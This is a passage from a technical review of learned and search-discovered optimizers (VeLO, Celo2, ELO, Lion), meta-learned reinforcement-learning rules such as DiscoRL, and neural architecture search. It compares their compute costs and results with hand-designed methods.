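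The two Sinv6 entries are learned optimizers, which Kasimbeg and colleagues describe as task-invariant and meta-trained on small tasks. Abhinav Moudgil, first author of the Celo papers, submitted them. The plain version earned points on three of the eight tasks (MRI reconstruction, translation and one kind of speech recognition), where it took 2.8 to 3.8 times as long as the fastest entry. It crashed on the advertising task and missed both ImageNet targets. The 75 in the other entry's name refers to announcing 75 percent of the steps to the optimizer, which Rezk and colleagues had already tried with VeLO.

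The entries with a learned update rule finished far behind an untuned NAdamW in the contest best suited to them. Optimizers meta-trained on small tasks were still far from practical use at that point. These entries came from one academic group with a small meta-training budget, so their scores do not show what a larger effort would have produced.

### Why optimizer comparisons go wrong

The competition's organizers needed about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines, or nearly 400,000 GPU-hours, to score all the entries. They put much of their effort into making the comparison fair, and their account helps interpret every other result here.

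The software implementation can affect training speed as much as the algorithm does. PyTorch and JAX, the two software libraries in the contest, initially differed in speed by up to 60 percent on the same task. One speech network ran twice as fast in PyTorch, which had a special kernel for it, until the organizers wrote a matching kernel for JAX. After these fixes, most remaining differences were within 12 percent, some favoring PyTorch and others JAX. Schedule-Free AdamW ran in PyTorch and its baseline in JAX, and its 8 percent lead is about as large as the remaining differences between the libraries.

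Tuning matters even more, because an optimizer's published formula leaves out the learning rate, the weight decay and the schedule, and a comparison depends on who sets them and how many trials each side gets. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend publishing each training algorithm with the range of settings to search and a protocol for searching it. Settings outside the optimizer can also decide the ranking. When Huang and colleagues trained image classifiers, they searched over the amount of random distortion of the training images separately for each optimizer. Learned optimizers did best with heavy distortion, while AdamW did best with a moderate amount, so using AdamW's setting for both would have made the learned optimizers look worse than they are.

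The result of a comparison also depends on what is counted. Counting steps favours optimizers whose steps are slow, while counting seconds makes the result depend on the hardware and the code. Training and validation targets also reward different behaviour, as VeLO's two scores showed.

### Celo: a schedule learned on tiny tasks

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach to VeLO with *Celo*, short for "compute-efficient learned optimizer", using only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training and four tasks. In each task, a network with one hidden layer of 32 units classifies images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. To vary the tasks, they multiplied the network's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000 in each trial. The network still computes the same function at the start, but its gradients change size, so the optimizer cannot rely on gradients of one particular scale.

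Celo has two parts, meta-trained one after the other. A per-weight network computes the update, and then an LSTM uses the loss and the progress of the run to set a single learning rate for the whole model, which makes Celo a controller as well as a learned rule. On unseen tasks, the LSTM warmed up the learning rate and then raised and lowered it, and it stretched this pattern to fit longer runs.

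Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo on 17 unseen tasks against 15 hand-designed optimizers. Adam got 15 tuning trials per task, and NAdamW got 1,000. Celo typically reached the final loss of the best Adam run in about 54 percent of the steps, a speed-up of 1.86. On a measure of final loss where 1 means as good as tuned Adam and higher is better, the learned update rule without its scheduler scored 0.99, Adam with a learned scheduler scored 1.06, and the full system scored 1.20.

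The test tasks were small, however. Every run lasted 2,000 steps, the same as the longest unroll in meta-training, and the language models processed at most 32 tokens at a time. The VeLO in the comparison was a smaller version that Moudgil and colleagues had meta-trained on the same four tiny tasks as Celo. Celo therefore beat VeLO's design when both had little meta-training compute, but it was not compared with the original VeLO, which took 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train.

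### Celo2 and its debt to Muon

Celo did not generalize to large models, and Moudgil and his co-authors attribute this to its learned schedule. In Celo2 they learned only the update rule and left the user to pick the learning rate and a standard schedule, as with AdamW. They also dropped the size output m, because the direction alone generalized better, and rescaled the network's output to a fixed typical size for each weight matrix. Meta-training on the same four image tasks took 4.5 GPU-hours.

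Celo2 stayed stable when training language models of 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights, and it outperformed both AdamW and VeLO. The largest model was about a million times the size of the networks used in meta-training. On Atari games, where a model learns from its own actions, Celo2 roughly matched a well-tuned AdamW and far outperformed VeLO.

Much of this may come from Muon. Before Celo2 applies its network's output to a weight matrix, it orthogonalizes it with the Newton–Schulz iteration, with the same five rounds and the same three constants that PyTorch uses for Muon. It also leaves embeddings and other weights outside the hidden matrices to AdamW, as Muon does. Side by side, the two rules differ in one place:

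$$\text{Muon: } O_t = \mathrm{orth}(M_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Celo2: } O_t = \mathrm{orth}\big(f_\phi(\text{features})\big)$$

Muon orthogonalizes a running average of the gradient, while Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of a learned network. Moudgil and colleagues tested this difference on the 124-million-weight model. With the same rescaling factor of 0.2 in both, the final validation loss was 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The default Celo2, without that factor, ended at 3.3679, slightly worse than Muon. Without repeated runs, the 0.0005 gap is far too small to show that Celo2 is better. Replacing Muon's average with a learned network seems to have changed almost nothing at this size.

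The learned optimizer Celo2 uses more memory than AdamW or Muon. Counting the weight itself, it stores about five numbers per weight, compared with three for AdamW and two for Muon. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, at four bytes per number, the two extra numbers over AdamW add about 3.2 terabytes of memory across the chips. Moudgil and colleagues also found that Celo2 took 1.3 times as long to run as AdamW because of the orthogonalization, a step Muon shares. At that ratio, an optimizer has to take over 23 percent fewer steps than AdamW to save time. The ratio should be lower where computing the gradient takes up more of each step.

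Moudgil and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part at a time, which suggest that the meta-training recipe needs careful tuning. On the 30-million-weight language model, a version without orthogonalization reached a validation loss of 3.81. The loss rose to 4.42 when this version was meta-trained without random rescaling of tasks, and to 4.13 when it had four hidden units per layer instead of eight. These gaps are hundreds of times larger than the one between Celo2 and Muon. They also picked the best variant by its results on a language model, so language modelling was not a wholly unseen domain, even though the meta-training contained only images.

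### ELO: learning longer runs from an expert

Celo2 still learned from unrolls of at most 2,000 steps. Huang and colleagues, from the same Montreal laboratory and Google DeepMind, developed ELO ("efficient long-horizon" learning), a meta-training method that gets around this limit. They observed that ordinary meta-training starts every unroll from random weights, so the optimizer trains mostly on the early steps and rarely on the later ones, where it tends to fail.

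ELO saves the network's state at the point in an unroll where the loss was lowest, since the loss stalled or diverged after that. Most later unrolls resume from the saved state. Because a resumed unroll can itself be saved and resumed, short unrolls add up to long runs. Meta-training reached step 91,221 of a single run when the chance of resuming was 90 percent, but only step 5,153 when it was 10 percent.

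Resuming often causes trouble early on, when the optimizer is still bad and its errors pile up. Huang and colleagues therefore start with imitation. They pick a hand-designed optimizer as the expert, and at each step they blend the weights that the expert would produce with those of the learned optimizer. The outer loop's objective is a similar blend:

$$L^{\text{meta}} = (1-\alpha)\,L^{\text{imitation}} + \alpha\,L^{\text{task}}$$

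During meta-training, α rises steadily from 0 to 1. The learned optimizer is trained only to copy the expert at first, and only to lower the loss by the end. The imitation term compares the direction and size of the optimizer's and expert's updates separately, and a weight of 0.7 on direction worked best. Without the expert, a high chance of resuming made meta-training unstable.

Muon was the best expert for the Celo2 design, so ELO-Celo2 contains Muon's orthogonalization and learns to copy Muon's updates during the first part of its meta-training. The whole process takes six and a half hours on one GPU, compared with just over five hours for Celo2 on the same machine.

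On image classification, a ResNet trained with ELO-Celo2 reached 76.1 percent accuracy, against 75.8 percent with AdamW. A vision transformer reached 76.4 percent with ELO-Celo2 and 74.0 percent with AdamW. These figures are averages of three runs. Huang and colleagues did not include Muon in the image tests, but they did in the language model tests. There, ELO-Celo2 ended with a lower validation loss than Muon at 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, Muon did better, although ELO-Celo2 still improved on Celo2.

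ELO-Celo2 beat Muon only at the two model sizes on which Huang and colleagues had made design choices. They selected the expert using results on the 30-million-weight model. They set the chance of resuming using results on the 124-million-weight model, mainly with a simpler optimizer than Celo2. They made no such choices at 1.3 billion weights, where the advantage disappeared. With only three sizes, this could be a coincidence, or the learned rule could transfer badly to larger models. Huang and colleagues say that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

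### A yardstick from hand-designed optimizers

An optimizer's advantage over AdamW on a small model can shrink as the model grows. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2026) compared optimizers on language models of 0.1 to 8 billion weights, tuning each optimizer separately. The speed-up of matrix optimizers such as Muon over AdamW fell from about 1.4 (29 percent fewer steps) at the smallest size to 1.1 (9 percent fewer) at the largest.

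Celo2 and ELO-Celo2 have their best results at 30 million and 124 million weights, near or below the bottom of that range. Both orthogonalize their updates, so much of their lead over AdamW at those sizes is probably shared by any matrix optimizer and would likely shrink as models grow, as it does for the others. The relevant comparison is therefore with Muon. In the tests so far, Celo2 performs about as well as Muon, while ELO does better than Muon on small models and worse at 1.3 billion weights.

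### Break-even for VeLO and Celo2

By the break-even rule, a procedure that took D compute to find saves compute overall only if the training it is used for would otherwise take more than D/s, where s is the fraction saved. For VeLO, D was 2.9 million TPU-hours. Its developers claimed a fourfold speed-up on half the tasks, a 75 percent saving. If VeLO saved nothing on the other half and all tasks otherwise took the same compute, s would average 37.5 percent, and VeLO would break even after replacing 7.8 million TPU-hours of ordinary training.

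| Assumed saving s | Training needed to repay VeLO | Number of runs at 100 TPU-hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (from the developers' claim) | 7.8 million TPU-hours | 78,000 |
| 9% (a good matrix optimizer at 8 billion weights) | 32 million TPU-hours | 324,000 |
| 0% or less (training loss in the re-test) | Never | Never |

The whole field could conceivably do 78,000 runs with an optimizer if it adopted one. But VeLO works only on fairly small models, so it needs a great many runs that each use little compute, and the re-test found no saving in training loss.

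VeLO could also save compute by removing the need for tuning. If a team normally trains five times to find good settings for Adam, such an optimizer removes four of the five runs, which would save far more than a faster update rule. Hand-designed methods now offer much of the same saving without meta-training. In the AlgoPerf competition, the self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW was about 10 percent faster than the externally tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both completed. It also used only one machine, while the baseline used five to try different settings.

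For Celo2, D is only 4.5 GPU-hours, so a 1 percent saving on a 500 GPU-hour training run recovers it. D should also include the failed recipes and the ablations, but even a hundred meta-training runs would use only 450 GPU-hours. Compared with AdamW, Celo2 probably recovers its meta-training compute on the first large model. Compared with Muon, s is about zero at 124 million weights and appears to be negative at 1.3 billion, so no number of runs would recover D. Researchers cut meta-training compute by a factor of several hundred thousand between VeLO and Celo2, but hand-designed optimizers improved enough in the same years to cancel the benefit.

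### The distance to a frontier run

The largest model in any of these tests has 1.3 billion weights, about a 300th of Llama 3 405B. Huang and colleagues trained their model for 19,274 steps, compared with about a million for Llama 3. The AlgoPerf tasks did not include pretraining a language model, and Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest adding one. Wen and colleagues show that rankings and margins shift between 0.1 and 8 billion weights, so there is little reason to expect a margin measured at 124 million to hold at several hundred billion.

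Tuning is another obstacle. In the small tests, researchers try at least seven learning rates and keep the best, which would take too much compute on a frontier model. For Celo2, the best learning rate fell from 0.000464 at 30 million weights to 0.00002 at 1.3 billion, a factor of 23. A developer who wanted to use it at 400 billion would need a formula for predicting the best learning rate from model size. Huang and colleagues propose combining their method with existing scaling rules, but have not tested this.

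Small runs also miss some kinds of failure. Moudgil and colleagues trained their language models with 32-bit numbers so that rounding errors would not be mistaken for faults in the optimizer, but large runs use shorter formats to save time and memory. They did test a 16-bit format on an image model and saw no instability. But an optimizer that fails once in a hundred runs could pass every test described here, and one such failure late in a run of two million GPU-hours would cancel out the computing time saved in many successful runs.

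These results don't show that a learned optimizer must lose at large scale. Celo2 and ELO were meta-trained on thumbnail-sized images for a few GPU-hours, and no published test has combined their designs with meta-training on language models at close to VeLO's scale. Moudgil and colleagues think that fine-tuning Celo2 on language models could improve it. The potential savings are also larger than the benchmarks suggest. One percent of the computation used to train DeepSeek's model is about 28,000 GPU-hours, more than 6,000 times what it took to meta-train Celo2. But to confirm a 1 percent gain at that size, a developer would have to train the model a second time with Muon, which would use roughly 100 times the computation saved.

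## Experiments in which update rules are discovered by search

VeLO and Celo2 store their update rules as the weights of a network. Researchers have also searched for rules that fit into a few lines of readable code. In reinforcement learning, others have kept a standard optimizer and used a network to set the targets an agent learns toward.

### Searching over formulas

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to propose update formulas. It built each formula from a fixed list of parts, such as the gradient g and its running average m, joined by simple operations. Two of its formulas became known as PowerSign and AddSign:

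$$\text{PowerSign: } e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)}\,g \qquad\qquad \text{AddSign: } \big(1+\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)\,g$$

PowerSign and AddSign both take larger steps where the current gradient has the same sign as its recent average. PowerSign multiplies the gradient by 2.72 if the signs agree and divides it by 2.72 if they disagree. AddSign doubles the gradient if they agree and sets it to zero if they disagree.

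In a later tuned test on a small image classifier, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured 77.4 percent accuracy for both formulas, against 78.9 percent for AdamW. They point out in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* that searches of this type could not change how the running average works, because they used fixed parts and small formulas.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real et al., 2020) started its search from empty programs. The search changed programs at random and kept those that scored best on small tasks, and it rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. When it started from an existing algorithm instead, it adapted the algorithm to the task, for example by adding learning-rate decay where the task needed faster convergence. These results count against Byrnes's doubt that an outer loop could invent a learning algorithm, but the main discovery was a known method and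 the tasks were tiny.

### How the search found Lion

Chen's team at Google, which included Real, combined the two approaches by searching over whole programs but starting from AdamW. Each program received the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two storage variables, so no candidate could need more memory than AdamW. Each program could use 45 mathematical functions. A mutation inserted, deleted or altered a line.

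The search needed to start from a good rule. The team first sampled more than two million programs at random, and the best of them was far worse than AdamW on a test task that needed little compute. The evolutionary search started with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each round, it picked two programs at random, copied and mutated the better one, and removed the oldest program.

To score a program, the search trained a shrunken network for up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip. It skipped training for the 89 percent of candidates that computed the same thing as an earlier program, so only 20,000 to 30,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in a search needed a training run. The full effort, including several restarts, took about 3,000 chip-days, or 72,000 chip-hours. VeLO's meta-training took 40 times as many chip-hours, though on different chips.

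As a control, Chen and colleagues let the search change only the constants in AdamW and gave this restricted search four times as much compute. The search over whole programs still found better rules, so its advantage on the test tasks did not come only from tuning AdamW's constants.

The real tasks could be more than 10,000 times as large as the small tasks used in the search, and a program can overfit the small ones. In half of 50 searches, results on a task about 500 times larger began to worsen early, while scores on the small task were still rising. The team therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline.

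The program that survived was odd. It clipped the gradient, took its arcsine, and computed a hyperbolic cosine that it overwrote before using. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way of taking its sign. The researchers removed the arcsine and the clipping after seeing no loss of quality. They also merged two averaging steps into one. With the constants that the search had found, the two steps together work out to

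$$v \leftarrow 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$$

Lion is partly a human design, because the researchers rounded the constants from the search to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.01g + 0.99v. The published rule therefore averages gradients over about 100 steps, while the rule from the search averaged them over about 330.

In its final form, Lion (short for "evolved sign momentum") updates each weight as follows:

$$c_t = 0.1\,g_t + 0.9\,m_{t-1}, \qquad m_t = 0.01\,g_t + 0.99\,m_{t-1}$$

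$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(c_t) - \eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

If the running average m of a weight is 0.02 and its new gradient is −0.1, then c is −0.01 + 0.018 = 0.008, and the weight falls by η. If the new gradient is −0.3 instead, c is −0.012 and the weight rises by η. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same distance at every step, and the gradients determine only the direction. Lion stores one running average per weight, as Muon does, and its steps ran 2 to 15 percent faster than those of AdamW or a similar optimizer.

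People had already designed optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient or of its average. The search that produced Lion added a second average, which gives the newest gradient more influence on the step than on the long-term memory. On images, Lion reached 79.5 percent accuracy, against 78.2 percent for taking the sign of a single average.

### Lion's claimed savings and later tests

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the accuracy of one image classifier from 75.5 to 77.4 percent, but the gain shrank to 0.65 points when they distorted the training images heavily. In image generation, Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. Their largest figure, a fivefold saving in compute, comes from comparing a network trained with Lion to a bigger one trained with AdamW, but the saving was only threefold when they measured accuracy on the standard ImageNet labels.

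Lion's results on language models got weaker as the data grew. On two academic datasets, it was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. But when the team trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens each, Lion's loss was no different at any point in training from that of Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Lion's models scored slightly higher on language tasks, and on one average the largest model scored 61.7 against 61.3. Chen and colleagues consider the loss arguably more reliable than those task scores.

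Other researchers have mostly found no gain from Lion on language models. *Adam-mini* (2024) introduced a competing optimizer, and its developers could not get Lion to match AdamW on two small models. On one of them, the loss spiked at every learning rate they tried. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) cites the developers of another rival optimizer, who found AdamW slightly better than Lion. It warns that researchers tend to tune their own optimizer best, a bias that could also have favoured Lion in Chen's paper.

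Independent comparisons of Lion are more informative. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) compared five optimizers, each at many learning rates, on models of 150 million to 1.2 billion weights and found no clear winner. One of the five was Signum, which takes the sign of a single average, so the second average that helped on images made little difference in these tests.

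In a tuned comparison, Wen and colleagues found that optimizers that treat each weight individually, including Lion, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's about 0.1, so using the same value for both would handicap one of them. They also doubled the speed of a popular AdamW baseline by changing only its learning rate, so many published twofold gains could come from comparison with a badly tuned AdamW.

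Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and found that Lion's rank depended on the batch size. It did badly with batches of 16,000 tokens, where noise often flips the sign of a gradient. With 262,000 tokens it was close behind the leaders, the hand-designed optimizers AdEMAMix and MARS. Chen's team had also found that Lion prefers large batches, and large language models use batches of millions of tokens, so these small tests may understate Lion's performance.

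At such batch sizes, though, Lion competes with Muon and SOAP, both hand-designed optimizers that work on whole matrices. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports that both stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space lacked the functions needed for advanced matrix methods such as Shampoo, the type of optimizer that later won the AlgoPerf competition's external-tuning track. Starting the search from AdamW also biased it toward similar rules.

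If Lion needed 10 percent less compute than AdamW, the savings would equal the compute used in the search that found it after 720,000 chip-hours of training. Google may have passed that point, since it uses Lion in its model for predicting clicks on search ads. For large language models, Chen's longest runs suggest almost no saving.

A later search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also found a rule that uses signs, though it kept Adam's division by gradient size. The rule gave more weight to recent gradients than Adam does, which its developers say may suit short training runs. The search's runs lasted only 500 steps, so this could be short-horizon bias again.

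### What an update rule decides in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text supplies the target, and the optimizer determines only how to change the weights to fit it. A reinforcement-learning agent gets only rewards, often rare and late, so its update rule must first construct a target.

DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm, has the agent predict the total future reward of each action. The target for a prediction is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state:

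$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,v_{\text{next}}$$

If the reward r is 1, the next state's estimated value is 5 and the discount γ is 0.9, the target is 5.5. If the agent had predicted 4, it raises its prediction. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the agent learns partly from its own estimates. Other algorithms also set a target for the policy, the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions.

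Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver showed in 2018 how an agent could learn parts of this rule, such as the discount, while it trains. Their method, the meta-gradient, treats the updated agent θ′ as a function of the rule's settings η and asks how changing η would have changed the agent's performance J on new experience τ′:

$$\theta' = \theta + U_\eta(\theta,\tau), \qquad \frac{\partial J(\theta',\tau')}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial J(\theta',\tau')}{\partial \theta'}\;\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}$$

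In the example above, suppose each update closes a tenth of the gap, so the prediction rises from 4 to 4.15. New experience then suggests that the true value is about 7. A discount of 0.91 would have put the target at 5.55 and the new prediction at 4.155, slightly closer to 7, so the outer loop uses the meta-gradient to raise the discount during the run.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) extended the search from a few settings of the update rule to the whole rule. Its learned policy gradient (LPG) is a network that determines both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. LPG was meta-trained on simple environments such as small grid worlds, with 960 agents learning in parallel for about ten billion steps in total. It developed a form of bootstrapping that was not built into it. Agents that used the rule also learned to play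 Atari games, although the paper reports only "non-trivial performance" there.

### DiscoRL

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2025, applied this approach on a larger scale. The project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a large population of agents, each learning in its own environment. All the agents use one shared network, the meta-network, as their update rule. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its updates are useless at first.

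Each agent outputs a policy and extra predictions with no meaning set by the designers. The meta-network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and returns targets for both outputs. An ordinary optimizer then updates the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. After some updates, the outer loop estimates the agents' performance and improves the meta-network using a meta-gradient computed through their updates. When discovery ends, the meta-network's weights stay fixed and new agents use it to learn from scratch.

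Oh and colleagues discovered two rules:

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Unseen environments used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 (103 in all) | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of three-dimensional tasks. Both rules worked on unseen environments with very different observations and actions, and on agents with far more weights than the agents used in discovery. Performance also rose with the number and variety of environments used for discovery. Oh and colleagues claim that DiscoRL beat the state of the art or came close to it on several benchmarks. They also found that the extra predictions had become meaningful, for example by anticipating large rewards.

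Discovering these update rules took a moderate amount of compute. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an independent study, puts the discovery of Disco103 at 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best version after roughly 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total.

On Atari, the usual measure is the human-normalized score, where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester. The leaderboard site Codesota lists a score of 1,386 for Disco57, fifth among its twelve entries, but not the method used to average the games. That method can change a ranking, since a few games on which machines score hundreds of times the human level can dominate a mean. The score also comes from new agents trained on the same 57 games used to discover the rule, so the results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the rule works well in general.

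### Independent tests of Disco103

DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, and outside researchers have tried it on small problems. Gaspard trained new agents for four million steps on six tasks, including four Atari games in which the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen. He also ran a small version of the discovery procedure, using 16 artificial games generated by random neural networks. The resulting rule, GREMLIN, took 616 GPU-hours and 225 million steps to discover. The table gives average scores over five agents, and higher is better.

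| Task | GREMLIN before discovery | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks, and Disco103's lead on Seaquest was smaller than the spread between agents. These conditions were very different from those of DiscoRL's discovery, in which agents learned from images with larger networks over lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps. GREMLIN is a partial replication that supports the method, since the discovered rule beat its untrained version on every game tested, but it does not confirm that such rules beat hand-designed ones.

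A difference in memory explains one of Disco103's apparent strengths. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) reversed the controls of a simple catching game partway through training. Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, leading by 0.516 on a normalized measure, but the two agents kept different amounts of past experience to learn from. DQN led by 0.090 when Luo gave them equal memories, and by 0.315 when the memory was cleared at the switch. Disco103 kept its advantage in other tests. After a similar reversal in a version of Breakout, it scored 8.8, while two standard hand-designed algorithms scored 5.2 and 5.3.

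Results with several agents also depend on the task and the length of training. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for training teams of agents. In a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after 131,000 steps and Disco103 was ahead after a million. In a cooking game, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partner they had trained with but 3.0 with unfamiliar partners. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

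### Why discovery has gone further in reinforcement learning

The best-supported explanation for the larger gains in reinforcement learning is that a learned rule there can also set the training targets, which the text already provides in pretraining. DiscoRL learns the targets and, in Gaspard's and Luo's tests, leaves the weight update to a conventional optimizer such as Adam. Where researchers learned only the weight update, the gains were small in both settings. Lion is close to older sign-based rules, and Celo2 roughly tied with Muon on a language model and with AdamW on Atari. The evidence is indirect because no experiment has compared a learned optimizer and a learned target rule on the same agents with equal tuning.

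Hand-designed competitors may also be weaker in reinforcement learning. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note that reinforcement learning often borrows algorithms from supervised learning that are not optimal for it, which would leave more room for improvement. But DQN's results against Disco103 in the small tests suggest that there is less room when the comparison is fair. Lion also looked much better before others tuned AdamW carefully, and nobody has yet tested Disco103 in a comparison as large as Semenov's.

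A third difference is how closely the discovery tasks resemble the tasks on which the rule is later used. Lion's search used 20-minute tasks to find a rule for runs that could be more than 10,000 times larger, and its advantage in loss vanished on the largest language datasets. During discovery, DiscoRL's agents trained for up to 200 million steps on real benchmark games, so its rule didn't have to generalize as far. GREMLIN's results fit this explanation. Its agents closed 96 percent of the gap between random play and DQN on held-out generated games, but they usually did much worse on games made by people.

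The compute needed for each trial does not explain the difference. Goldie and colleagues point out that scoring a candidate is quick in supervised learning but slow in reinforcement learning, where each one needs time in a simulator. They avoided program search partly for that reason. Total compute does not explain it either, since VeLO, a supervised effort, used far more than DiscoRL. The meta-gradient does get more information from each trial, because it gives a direction for every weight of the rule, while program search gets one score per trained network.

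Developers of language models have the most to gain from a better reinforcement-learning rule, but Luo says they use PPO and GRPO, which people designed. PPO limits how far one update can shift the policy, and GRPO scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. In a forum post, *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, a programmer offers a PyTorch version of Disco103 for experiments with language models but gives no results. One obstacle is the number of actions, because Disco103 uses predictions that depend on the action. These take little computation for the 18 moves of an Atari joystick but could take much more for a language model that chooses among 100,000 or more tokens at each step.

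## Architecture search compared with random search and expert design

Architecture search changes the network itself, whereas the search that produced Lion changed the rule that trains it. The best-known results from architecture search date from 2016 to 2021, and many researchers have compared them with networks picked at random. These comparisons help separate what the search program contributes from what people decided before it started.

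*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes three parts of any architecture search. The search space is the set of networks the program may propose. The search method determines which of them to try next. The evaluation method estimates how good each candidate is, for example by training it briefly and measuring its accuracy on held-out data.

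People define the search space by hand, and it is usually enormous. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) let their program choose from four filter heights, four filter widths and four filter counts for each layer of an image classifier. That makes 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ designs for a 15-layer network, before counting the possible connections between layers. But all these networks are convolutional, because Zoph and Le had already decided that every layer would slide small filters across the image.

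Most of the comparisons use two small datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of thumbnail photographs in ten classes. Penn Treebank is a collection of text, and researchers report results on it as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

### Reinforcement learning and evolution

In Zoph and Le's search, the search method is itself a network, a small LSTM called the controller. It writes out a design one choice at a time, much as a language model writes text. The program trains the resulting network for 50 passes through the data, measures its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images, and cubes that accuracy to get a reward R. It then adjusts the controller's weights in the direction

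$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\,(R_k-b)$$

m is the number of networks in the batch, a₁ to a_T are the choices that make up one design, P is the probability the controller gave each choice, and b is a running average of earlier results. Suppose a network reaches 94 percent accuracy when recent ones have typically reached 92 percent. Cubing these accuracies gives an R of 0.831 and a b of about 0.779, so R − b is about 0.05, and every choice in that design becomes slightly more likely. A good choice in a bad design becomes less likely, and only averaging over thousands of networks corrects such mistakes.

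The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says this took two weeks, while *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) says 21–28 days, so the search used between 11,000 and 22,000 GPU-days. The best network misclassified 4.47 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65 percent. The best versions of DenseNet, a hand-designed network, had reached 3.74 and 3.46 percent.

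The controller produced a worse network when it also chose how far each filter moves between positions. The error rate was 6.01 percent, against 5.50 percent when Zoph and Le fixed that distance. For Penn Treebank, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a network such as an LSTM applies at every word. The resulting network reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. But Li and Talwalkar list a perplexity of 57.3 for an ordinary LSTM with better regularization (measures against overfitting) and fewer than half as many weights.

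Later searches designed only a small block, the cell, and people decided how to stack copies of it. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) introduced this approach with NASNet, whose search took about 2,000 GPU-days. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues searched the same space by evolution in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). Their program keeps 100 trained networks, alters copies of good ones and discards the oldest, much as the Lion search later did with its programs. Because it discards the oldest instead of the worst, a design survives only if it trains well repeatedly, so one lucky run cannot dominate the search.

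Real and colleagues also ran a careful early comparison. They gave evolution, reinforcement learning and random search the same code and 20,000 networks each, on 450 GPUs for about a week, and repeated every search five times. Evolution improved fastest and ended level with reinforcement learning, and both beat random search. On ImageNet, the evolved network AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 81.5 percent for the best hand-designed network of similar size. It reached 83.9 percent after the team enlarged it by hand to 469 million weights. The comparison with hand design is less controlled than the one with random search, because the hand-designed networks used older training methods.

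### Weight sharing and gradient-based search

These searches trained every candidate from scratch and then discarded its weights. ENAS, which Pham and colleagues published in 2018, avoids this with weight sharing. It builds one large network in which every candidate is a path, so all candidates with the same filter in the same position use the same weights. A controller picks a path, the program trains the weights along it on a batch of data, and the program can then score thousands of other paths without training them separately. A search took about half a GPU-day, roughly 1/4,000 of the GPU time NASNet's search took.

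DARTS, from Liu, Simonyan and Yang in the same year, needs no controller. During the search, each connection computes a weighted mixture of all the available operations o:

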